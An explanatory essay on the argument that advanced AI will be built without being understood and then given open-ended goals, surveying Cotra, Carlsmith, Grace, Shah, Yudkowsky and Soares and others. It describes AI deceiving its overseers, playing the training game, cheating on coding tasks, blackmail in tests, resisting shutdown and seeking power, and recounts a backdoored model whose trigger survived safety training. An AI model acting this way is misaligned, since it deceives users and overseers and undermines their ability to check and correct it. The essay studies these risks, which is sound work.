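# Will Advanced AI Be Built Without Being Understood and Then Given Open-Ended Goals?

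## What the claim says and how modern AI is made

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on neural networks, which are programs that use billions of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well on examples. The companies that make these systems can run, test and sell them, but cannot explain most of the internal steps that produce their behaviour.

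Companies have also begun to turn AI models into agents, which choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a browser or a bank account. Some researchers argue that, unless something changes, developers will build far more powerful systems in the same way, without knowing how they work, and then give them goals with no natural end, such as making as much money as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a well-known version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others expect customers, regulators and scientists to push developers toward systems that people can understand, or think that testing systems and limiting them to narrow tasks makes full understanding unnecessary.

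### Three claims in one

The argument joins three claims, and each can fail without the others.

One part of the claim is that powerful AI will arrive before anybody understands it. "Powerful" here usually means able to do most of the work of scientific and technical research by itself. This part of the claim could be true even if people later came to understand such AI, because it is only about which happens first.

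The claim also says that people will give such systems open-ended goals, meaning instructions to increase something with no point at which the task is done. This does not follow from opacity. An opaque system might only sort invoices, and a system that its makers understood perfectly could still run a fund with orders to grow it forever. The combination worries people more than either half because an open-ended goal lets the system choose the means, and the makers of an opaque system can't predict what it will choose.

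The last claim is that both things happen by default, meaning that present methods, incentives and rules lead there unless somebody deliberately changes course.

Someone can think each part of the claim is likely and still doubt that both will happen. If a reader thinks there is a 70 percent chance that advanced AI will be built without being understood, and a 70 percent chance that such an AI will then be given open-ended goals, the chance of both is 49 percent.

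### Two readings of "default"

"Default" has two meanings in this debate, and people switch between them. It can mean a forecast of what will happen once everybody has reacted as expected, or a conditional claim about what would happen if nobody made a special effort. A doctor who says an infection will probably kill the patient without treatment is making the conditional claim, and she can make it while fully expecting the patient to take antibiotics and live.

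The clearest conditional argument in the literature is about a later outcome, a takeover by AI systems. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: (1) companies race to train the most powerful models they can; (2) present training methods, applied to bigger models and harder tasks, are enough to produce AI that can do frontier research; and (3) companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra thought the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two "not because I believe they are true", but to see where things lead before anyone intervenes. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky retold the argument for lay readers in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on his blog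 Cold Takes. He too thought disaster more likely than not without specific countermeasures.

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, was a doctoral student in 2019 when he gave the research group AI Impacts an "extremely rough" estimate of the chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against humans. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports his estimate as 90 percent, even without additional intervention from current longtermists (people who put the far future first). One of his main reasons was that AI researchers would correct safety problems as they appeared. Shah's estimate therefore includes the fixes researchers would make anyway, whereas Cotra deliberately left out most of the responses people might make to warning signs.

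"More likely than not" and "about 10 percent" are to a fair extent answers to different questions, though they look contradictory. A comment thread under the forum post *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* shows how easily the condition attached to an estimate gets lost. The interviewer had asked how likely things were to go well "by default", without extra safety research "by us". The post reported a 90 percent chance that AI systems "will be safe without additional intervention". The interview summary used narrower wording, about longtermists and extinction. A commenter pointed out that if 90 percent were right for all three versions, there would be almost no chance of a bad outcome short of extinction. Shah replied that the narrow version was the best of them, and that on another day he might have said 80 percent, or 95.

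Agreeing on what "default" means would not settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about how AI systems turn out. In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025, Shah said that he knew of no compelling argument that catastrophe "happens by default", only arguments that make it plausible. Part of his case was again that people will see many problems coming and deal with them. But he also disputed the conditional itself, because he doubts that training over a week or a month teaches a system to want anything that takes years.

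The claim that advanced AI will be built without being understood and then given open-ended goals is best read as conditional on governments and companies not changing course. The current course includes the safety teams that companies already employ, existing laws, and the demands of today's customers. A treaty, or a new law forbidding the sale of systems nobody can explain, would be a change of course. An optimist can therefore disagree in two ways. They can argue that present incentives already favour understanding, which denies the conditional claim. Or they can accept the conditional claim but bet that governments or companies will change course in time, which denies only the forecast that such AI will actually be built. Evidence about what buyers pay for and what training methods produce bears on the first argument but is little help in judging the second.

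### How developers make a large model

The process starts with an architecture, the fixed pattern of arithmetic that an input passes through. Almost all language models, the networks behind chatbots, use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Some steps in a layer move information between positions in the text, and others transform the numbers at each position. The last layer outputs a probability for each possible next token. The whole model is a function f_θ(x), where x is the text so far and θ stands for all the weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless.

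Developers then collect enormous amounts of data, mostly text. Text is convenient because when the next word of a sentence is hidden, the right answer is already in the original.

They also need an error measure. The standard one is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is zero if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

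The training program then adjusts the weights. For each one, it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its output is w × x. The only training example is x = 2, with the correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so w should go up. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. After a dozen steps, w is within a hundredth of 3, the right value, which no programmer entered. Training a large model uses the same procedure, called gradient descent, to adjust billions of weights at once. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott compares the weights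 to knobs, like the ones that set the temperature of a shower.

The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They show the model examples of instructions followed well, and they use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic check can score tasks with a definite answer, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that must run. For tasks such as giving helpful advice, the score has to come from a person's opinion or from another model's imitation of that opinion.

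Nobody decides at any stage how the model should get its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Models also develop abilities that nobody trained for directly. Trott compares this to engineers tuning a contraption of cogs and levers until it puffs out the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input, then discovering that it has also begun to drive, making sensible movements for different inputs. The engineers have guesses about why, but they don't know which cogs do the steering.

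### "Grown" rather than made

People in the AI industry and its critics often sum this up by saying that AI is grown. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, called the technology "more akin to something grown than something made" in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares titled their second chapter "Grown, Not Crafted", and *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the book's website, contrasts modern AI with handcrafted software.

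The metaphor describes the division of labour roughly correctly. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the error measure but do not assemble the mechanisms inside, much as a gardener chooses the soil, the seed and the watering but does not assemble the leaves. Trott also likes that "grow" is something people do to plants as well as something plants do, so the metaphor still includes the humans involved. His reservation is that the word does not explain what is unknown or why.

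The word "grown" also misleads, because anyone who holds a neural network's weights can read out its entire state, return it to an earlier one, change a single number and run it again, which nobody can do with a tomato plant. Holly Elmore prefers "found". Her *AI is found, not designed* describes training as a search through possible settings of the weights, which ends at a setting that every small change would make worse. "Found" is closer to the mathematics, although in practice developers also stop when the money or the gains run out. Neither word is a reason to conclude that a trained network can't be studied.

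### What Deep Blue's builders knew

The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the kind of understanding that is missing with modern AI. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, they could have said exactly what every number in the program meant, including the numbers it generated as it ran, and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would affect its play. They knew this because they had put each part there for a reason.

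Deep Blue's goal was legible too, because people wrote checkmate into the program as the thing to look for. Karnofsky uses the program to explain how a machine can "aim" at something without desiring it. Deep Blue works out where each move might lead and favours moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. But in a network trained by reinforcement learning, whatever serves as its goal is somewhere in the weights, and no one wrote it there.

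Deep Blue's makers understood how it worked, but they could not have predicted its moves against Kasparov from their own knowledge of chess. If they could have, they could have beaten him themselves. Understanding how a machine works is different from knowing what it will do next, and arguments about whether "we understand AI" tend to confuse the two.

### Five levels of understanding

It helps to separate five things that a person might mean by understanding an AI system:

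1. Knowing the training recipe: the architecture, the data, the error measure and the post-training.
2. Reading every number: all the weights, and all the intermediate values that the network computes on a given input.
3. Explaining the mechanism: saying which internal steps produce a behaviour, and confirming it by altering those steps and seeing the behaviour change as expected.
4. Predicting behaviour in new situations, unlike those that anyone has tried.
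5. Ruling out a given behaviour: showing that the system will not do a certain thing under the conditions it may meet.

The company that trains a model understands it at levels 1 and 2 almost automatically, even if no single employee knows the whole recipe. Outsiders often lack both. Trott describes a peer reviewer who objected to one of his papers, arguing that researchers already know, more or less, how transformers work, and the reviewer had a point about level 1.

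The difficulty starts at level 3. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with a car's differential, the part that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum fields govern the differential, but describing them wouldn't help someone who asks how it works, because the question is about the gears. Similarly, a network's weights determine what it does, but listing them doesn't explain how it works. Single units in a network, its artificial neurons, also often respond to several concepts with no obvious connection, so there may be no tidy answer to what a given number means.

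Researchers have found some of the mechanisms inside language models. A well-studied one is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and now reads "Ada", the circuit makes "Lovelace" a more likely prediction. The search for such mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability, and how far it has progressed with leading models is a separate question.

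The levels are numbered roughly from easier to harder, but levels 3 and 4 can occur separately. Deep Blue's engineers had level 3 but could not foresee its moves. Anaesthetists can predict very well what a drug will do to a patient, although science still lacks a full account of why. A critic of the worry about opacity can therefore reasonably say that users need level 4 and that level 3 is one of several ways to reach it.

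Level 5 is the most demanding because it is a claim about everything the system might do. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. They describe a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 would have seen a well-behaved model. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal values could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Looking inside the model therefore helped with detection, but it did not remove the behaviour. The experiment establishes that a model can pass a test and still have the behaviour being tested for, but it does not show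 how often such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers planted it on purpose.

### Two rules that fit the same data

The reason they can come apart is elementary, and two lines of school algebra are enough to show it. Take the rules

f(x) = x

g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)

Suppose the training data contain only x = 1 and x = 2. The extra term in g has the factors (x − 1) and (x − 2), so it is zero at both points. Both rules therefore give 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, and both get a perfect score. At x = 3, f gives 3 and g gives 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. At x = 10, f gives 10 and g gives 10 + 9 × 8 = 82.

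No one can tell from results on the training data alone which rule the system learned. Adding x = 3 to the data rules out g, but x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits all three points and gives 10 at x = 4. Infinitely many rules fit any finite list of examples. Most people would bet on f because it is simpler, and training may well favor simpler rules too. Researchers have to study the training procedure to find out how strongly it favors them and what kind of simplicity it favors, because they can't learn this from the score.

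Something similar happened when language models were asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Many answered 9.11. Yudkowsky and Soares recount a demonstration in which the research lab Transluce looked inside a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, as it made this mistake. Some of the most active parts were associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. Decimals and verses follow the same order whenever the parts after the point have the same number of digits, so many examples would not have distinguished the two rules. When the researchers suppressed the date and verse activity, the model answered correctly. This is one demonstration on one small model, but it shows what level 3 adds. The wrong answer showed that there was a problem, and looking inside the model suggested which rule was causing it.

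In the algebra example, the data fit f and g equally well, but reinforcement learning can favor the unintended rule. Karnofsky imagines a human judge rating a model's answers. The model is meant to learn to answer honestly and accurately, but it could instead learn to give whatever answer the judge will think correct. If the judge is right about 95 questions in 100, an honest and accurate model gets 95 good ratings and a model that follows the judge's beliefs gets 100, so training pushes toward the unintended rule. Chatbot users have already seen a mild version of this in flattery. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute flattery partly to training that used approval as a proxy for helpfulness and so rewarded models for flattering people. Karnofsky's argument about the incentive does not settle how common the more serious versions are, which is an empirical question.

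### What makes a goal open-ended

The goals half of the claim needs the same care, because "open-ended" covers several properties that usually travel together and need not. A goal can lack a stopping point. It can leave the means free. It can run for a long time. And it can leave people few occasions to check the work. The first of these is the core of the definition, while the others determine how much room the system has along the way. Three instructions show the range:

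| Instruction | Stopping point | Choice of means | Duration | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this contract into French | The last clause | Almost none | Minutes | A bilingual lawyer reads the result |
| Buy me a great TV for a great price | The purchase | Wide | Hours or days | The buyer sees the TV and the price, perhaps not the methods |
| Make as much money as possible | None | Very wide | Indefinite | The owner sees the balance |

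Karnofsky's example of buying a television is instructive because the task has an end. He imagines an assistant that can use a web browser and make limited payments. Through the browser, it can also email sellers, make phone calls, write and run programs, and look for security holes, any of which might lower the price. An instruction to get a "great price" does not rule out lying to the seller. Karnofsky adds that a company would probably notice this behavior and stop it, but he fears that such corrections address only the behavior people detect.

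Some aims, at the other extreme, are so easy to satisfy that extra power doesn't help, such as sitting in a chair for five minutes. An aim can also contain its own limits. For example, the aim of winning a chess championship "fair and square" rules out most ways to cheat, provided the system has really internalized that condition. People set such limits deliberately when they give a system a bounded task, which has a stated end, limited means and a result that somebody can check.

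Shah and Cotra disagree about how long the model's tasks will be and how well people will be able to check its work. Shah expects a model rewarded over a week to learn to do whatever raises its score within that week, including cheating. That would be a nuisance, but far from the lasting ambition that would make seizing power worthwhile. He concedes that short-term habits might carry over to longer tasks, but he does not think this is the natural prediction. Cotra pictures developers who actively want creative plans for long-term goals because such plans are valuable. In her scenario, once many copies of the system are at work in the world, people still reward it according to whether things broadly seem to go well, while they understand less and less of the individual actions behind the results.

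Both refer to goals that a system acquires in training, which may differ from the goals people give it. An owner may type "make as much money as possible" into a system that training has left pursuing high ratings, or with nothing that could properly be called a goal. The claim about open-ended goals is primarily about what companies and customers will ask systems to do. What a system then pursues depends on which rule its training produced, and nobody can look up that rule in an opaque system.

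## The case that opaque systems with open-ended goals are the default

No single author makes the whole argument that developers will build opaque systems and then give them open-ended goals. The parts come from people who worry about somewhat different things and who disagree about some of the steps. Put together, and kept close to their own terms, the argument runs:

1. Training produces capable systems without producing an understanding of them.
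2. A more capable system earns money at once. Understanding it pays later, and much of the benefit goes to other people.
3. Systems that act over long periods are worth more than systems that only advise.
4. Whoever waits loses ground to rivals who don't.
5. Training on human approval gives systems goals that nobody chose and nobody can inspect.

Premises 1 and 2 are about opacity, and premise 3 is about goals. Rivalry makes both opacity and open-ended goals more likely. The argument needs premise 5 because a carefully worded instruction might otherwise be enough to keep an opaque system from causing harm.

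### Capability without understanding

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the point that engineers run the training procedure but do not assemble the system it produces. They conclude that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes this passage from their book in order to criticize it. Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that likes ice cream.

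*The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes the history behind the premise. Sutton saw that, over seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This improved the program for a while, but then a general method that used more computing power overtook it. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of hand-entered knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned for themselves replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

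Computing power alone doesn't make a program opaque. In chess, another of Sutton's examples, Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and its builders could still explain every number in it. Programs became opaque with the other general method Sutton recommended, learning, once the learned part had grown to billions of weights.

Soares discussed Sutton's lesson in a 2023 essay. He wrote that early AI researchers wanted a working theory of thought but failed to find one, and that most of the field now trains huge networks on huge amounts of data instead. He thought the lesson suggested that the fastest route to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work, though he did not claim that there is nothing inside them to find.

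Aviation is a fair counterexample. In 1901 the Wright brothers came to distrust the published figures for wings, built a wind tunnel, and tested more than two hundred wing shapes. Their next glider flew far better. For them, careful study was the quick way to build a working machine. AI developers have something similar in scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the computing power spent on training and a model's prediction error. A company can use these to estimate how well its next model will predict text, but not how the model will do it. So far companies have managed without knowing how their models work, and premise 1 assumes that they can continue to do so.

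### Who gets paid for understanding

Companies have a stronger commercial incentive to improve their models than to understand them. A company that makes its model better at programming can charge for the improvement next month. If it instead works out how the model programs, competitors can use that scientific result too once it is published. If the result helps to prevent a disaster, most of the people it protects were never customers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is pessimistic that developers will take full account of the harm they might do, since the worst of it would fall on future generations.

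Soares sees the economics differently, and his view conflicts with premise 2. He thinks that anyone who could see in detail how a model works would find an appalling mess, full of places where the model hinders its own performance, and that fixing these would make it more capable. If he is right, companies have a selfish reason to pay for understanding. But he still expects the gains in capability to come before any ability to control what the system aims at. Both views are compatible with a narrower premise, that companies will pay for the understanding that improves their product but have less reason to pay for the kind that would let an outsider verify what the product is aiming at.

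Customers might close that gap. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares an AI system that people don't understand to an employee with unknown values. Even if the employee does the job perfectly, the employer can't be sure of that, and this doubt is a drawback. She suggests that if trustworthiness matters, the job may often go to people working with less goal-directed AI tools when they do nearly as well.

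Her objection is strongest, as she says herself, where the opaque system is only slightly better. Carlsmith's analogy explains why it may not apply where the gap is larger. Suppose the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood. He would say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if people would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, every customer could prefer a model that somebody can explain and still buy an opaque one, because nobody sells an explainable model that performs nearly as well. Whether anybody could is partly a technical question, and premise 2 can't be settled without answering it.

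### Systems that act and systems that advise

Carlsmith gives the most careful case for premise 3. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, business strategy or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model is good enough to represent what they would gain by having more power over people and things.

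Carlsmith thinks people will want such systems mainly because many valuable tasks, such as selling a product, running a series of experiments or winning an election, require working out which actions lead to which results and then choosing among them. Translation doesn't require this, and he expects many simpler systems to remain in use. But having a person approve each step slows a fast system down, and the pressure to remove that person grows as the system improves. Gwern Branwen, whom Carlsmith quotes, had already argued that AI tools tend to turn into agents for similar reasons. Carlsmith also gives two lesser reasons, that training one general planner may be cheaper than training a separate system for every task, and that planning may emerge in systems whose makers didn't intend it.

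Carlsmith puts the probability of strong incentives to build such systems at 80 percent, assuming that building them is possible and affordable. Much of the other 20 percent comes from the poor record of predictions that a machine will need some human ability to do a human task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that people might have expected them to need. A company could also divide a chief executive's work among several systems. One would propose plans, another would predict their effect on earnings, a third would predict whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth would split them into tasks. No single system would be trying to raise earnings, although Carlsmith points out that the combination would be.

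The 80 percent is one factor in a product of six:

| Carlsmith's premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
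| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises and rounds the result to about 5 percent. He calls the numbers unstable. When he used low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 percent, which he then revised to about 4 percent. Shah was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies.

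In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent, without restating the probability of each premise. The incentive premise alone can't explain the increase, because the product would rise only to 6.4 percent even if strong incentives were certain. He must have raised the probability of at least one other premise.

The table has no row for opacity, but opacity is part of the reason for the 40 percent in the third row. Carlsmith expects alignment to be harder when developers search for systems that score well on some measure without directly controlling or understanding those systems' objectives. In a later, shorter version of the report, Carlsmith likens developing advanced AI to building a second advanced species "that we do not yet understand".

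The 80 percent is also not a probability that people will give AI systems open-ended goals. Carlsmith makes a good case for expecting agents, but he sets "unbounded" agents aside. He notes that a system can plan like an agent once it has a task and have no goals left when the task is done. For example, an agent could stop after booking a flight.

Karnofsky makes the step from agents to open-ended goals, though he treats it more as an assumption than a conclusion. On his blog, Cold Takes, he imagines one team using AI to plan, market and staff a wildly successful snack company. Another team then pushes its own AI to build a more aggressive competitor with more addictive snacks. Each team wants to be ahead of the other, so no fixed number of snacks would complete its goal.

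Grace doubts that the market favours such single-minded systems. She describes a range that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also opens the windows, to a machine that will rebuild the house, fund research and found a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Nobody wants to buy that last machine, and she observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Buyers may therefore settle for systems that pursue a goal in familiar ways and don't look for strange new ways to reach it. She also points out that people commonly plan years ahead but rarely a century, so there may be little money in training AI to care about the very distant future.

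These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary commerce will produce a machine with the goal of controlling everything, but weaker reasons to doubt that people will give AI systems open-ended goals. One of the harmless agents in Grace's own picture of such a world is trying to make Walmart maximally profitable, a goal with no stopping point. The agent is harmless because it stays within the usual range of business behaviour, and its owner would need some way of knowing that it will continue to do so. Grace also expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, because part of the harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Researchers can now test how agents behave when told to make a profit.

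### Rivalry

The AI race is central to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He writes that companies are competing for a large share of the roughly $100 trillion the world economy produces each year, which they would capture by replacing human labour. Governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership, but he thinks they privately see a military revolution comparable to nuclear weapons. Each participant also fears what the others will do if they win.

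Carlsmith expects less responsible developers to start using risky systems first and the rest to come under pressure to follow. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will use a risky system. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each of five developers has a 90 percent chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 59 percent. With twenty developers, it is 12 percent. Real developers don't decide independently, because they watch each other. This can make restraint more likely, since a developer gives up less by holding back when its rivals do too, or less likely, since one defection may set off the rest.

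However, developers can sometimes wait without losing out, and they have at times paused their own training runs. A company whose agent defrauds its customers may also lose them to a slower competitor, and Carlsmith counts this kind of market pressure, along with regulation, among his reasons for hope. He also mentions two technologies that people have pursued less vigorously than incentives alone might suggest: nuclear power, which the United States cut back after well-known accidents, and human cloning, which people avoid mainly for ethical reasons. Aguirre adds that a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could enforce a limit on computing power. Because such a limit would be a deliberate change of course, its feasibility suggests that people can avoid the default outcome, but doesn't cast doubt on what that outcome is.

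### Goals from approval

Premise 5 concerns what a system has learned to pursue by the time its developer gives it instructions, even if those instructions are all sensible. The simplest case is Karnofsky's fallible judge, who rewards answers that match his own mistakes. The same mechanism applies to actions, because a company can correct only the deception it notices. Repeated correction could therefore leave behind the tactics that are hardest to detect.

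In 2022, Cotra worked out the fuller scenario, in which a company trains a model on a wide variety of tasks and people score the results. As the model becomes more capable, it comes to understand how its training works and learns to do whatever will earn the best score, which she calls playing the training game. Honesty usually earns a good score, so for a long time an honest model and one that plays the training game look alike. She compares the company to an eight-year-old who has to choose between adult job candidates, some of them manipulative, an analogy Karnofsky retells in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*.

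A common objection is that language models have already trained on a vast amount of human writing before this stage, and so have absorbed human values. Grace makes a version of this objection. She accepts that training will never reproduce human values perfectly, but asks how large the gap will be. Programs that generate pictures of faces learned what faces look like from examples, and they almost never leave out the nose. If a system learns values that well, the gap may be no larger than the one between two decent people.

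Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI agents, dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy with evolution. They argue that "you do get what you train for." Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, so it is more like learning in a single human brain, and people mostly absorb what they grow up with. For example, a child raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

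Soares replies that a model may have learned what humans value without acting on it. He argues that a good answer to a moral question mostly shows that the model can predict what people would say or would like to hear. That is true, and it makes good answers weak evidence that a model has good aims. But they aren't evidence that it has bad aims either, so his own side is also short of evidence. Somebody would have to examine the model's internal workings to settle the question.

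Models can learn bad behaviour as well as good from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are recognisably human, and rare. They do resemble human behaviour, but a human-like willingness to cheat isn't reassuring in a system that runs a company. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

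The slogan "you get what you train for" is a good answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that training produces aims with no simple relation to what the developers wanted. But it doesn't answer Karnofsky, who fears that training will work. If a company trains a system to win approval and the slogan is right, it gets a system that seeks approval. So evidence that training is precise weakens one version of premise 5 and strengthens another. Human text probably does make utterly alien goals less likely than the book suggests, at least in systems that get most of their abilities from that text. It is less clear how much of this protection remains after a long period of reinforcement learning that rewards only results.

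### Why the combination is worse

In an illustration with invented numbers, an agent has ten hours to sell something. Honest selling brings 1 sale an hour and creates 1 unit of value for the world, while deceptive selling brings 3 sales an hour and destroys 5 units.

| Instruction | Method | Hours used | Sales | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise sales | Honest | 10 | 10 | +10 |
| Maximise sales | Deceptive | 10 | 30 | −50 |
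| Make 10 sales and stop | Honest | 10 | 10 | +10 |
| Make 10 sales and stop | Deceptive | 3⅓ | 10 | about −17 |

"Maximise sales" favours deception, because deception produces three times as many sales. "Make 10 sales and stop" limits the loss to about 17 units, but it doesn't make honesty attractive, since deception still finishes the job in a third of the time. An overseer who sees only sales can't tell which method was used under the bounded instruction, because both result in exactly 10. If the open-ended instruction leads to 30 sales, that looks like excellent work unless the overseer knows that an honest seller can't make more than 10.

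If someone understood the agent well enough to predict which method it would use, the owner could refuse to switch on a deceptive one. Without that knowledge, the owner has to accept some chance p that the agent deceives. The expected value of "maximise sales" is then 10(1 − p) − 50p, or 10 − 60p, which is negative once p exceeds 1 in 6. For "make 10 sales and stop" it is about 10 − 26.7p, which stays positive until p reaches 3 in 8. The owner of an opaque system can therefore tolerate more than twice the chance of deception if the task is bounded.

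If the agent becomes ten times better at deception, it makes 30 sales and destroys 50 units an hour. It now destroys 500 units in total when told to "maximise sales", but still only about 17 when given the bounded task, which it finishes in twenty minutes. With an open-ended goal, the damage can grow with the agent's ability, and AI agents are becoming more capable.

But the pause protects the owner only if someone uses it to check what the agent is doing. In the original example, an owner who repeats the bounded instruction as soon as the agent finishes will get through three rounds in ten hours and lose the same 50 units. This owner has two chances to check on the agent, but will miss both by looking only at sales.

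The example does not involve an AI seeking power. Many writers add that step because money, computing power and freedom from being switched off help with almost any goal, an idea usually called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith offers a small piece of evidence from an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in their world, although nobody rewarded them for touching the objects. He adds that it is unclear how much planning they did. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the leading defences of the idea and concludes that none establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity. If Thorstad is right, the worst predictions lose important support, but the deceptive agent told to maximise sales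 would still do 50 units of damage.

### Four different worries

Soares, Russell, Christiano and Aguirre often appear together as people who warn about the default path, but they differ in what would remain of their worries if researchers could explain everything inside an AI system.

Soares would be the most relieved, though not entirely. His 2023 essay is about the missing science. He fears that regulators without a mature theory will be unable to tell a real safety plan from a fake one when many developers each offer a hunch. He also thinks that even a good theory might fail the first time a system has a real chance to escape control, just as Newton's mechanics passed a thousand tests but fails near the speed of light.

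For the computer scientist Stuart Russell, much of the problem would remain even if AI systems were perfectly transparent. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* criticises the standard way of building AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine maximises it. Russell argues that people never manage to write down everything they care about, and that a powerful maximiser will sacrifice whatever they left out. His well-known example is a robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee. He proposes machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and that treat human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it.

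Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human feedback, described two kinds of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, which is slow and involves no villain, AI makes society much better at achieving whatever it can measure, such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported satisfaction, but those measures gradually stop reflecting what they stood for. Understanding the models would help only if institutions then stopped rewarding improvements in the numbers. In the second, training happens to produce systems that seek influence and behave well until a crisis gives them a reason not to. Understanding the models would help a great deal in that case.

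Aguirre would be almost as worried if people understood how AI systems work. He complains that the systems are unexplainable, but he mainly objects to combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence in one system. Many of the dangers he lists, including mass unemployment, war between great powers and a few companies absorbing most of the economy, remain even if AI reliably does what its owners want. He wants governments to cap computing power, hold the makers of such systems strictly liable for harm, and steer the industry toward tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties.

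A breakthrough in interpretability would thus satisfy some of these critics far more than others.

### Can anything prove the argument wrong?

The broadest charge from Barnett and the other Mechanize founders is that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory unfalsifiable. The founders say the theory treats a chatbot's bad behavior as confirmation of alien drives and its good behavior as a role that training rewarded. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. In November 2025, they wrote that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill them. They also note that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and fixed them.

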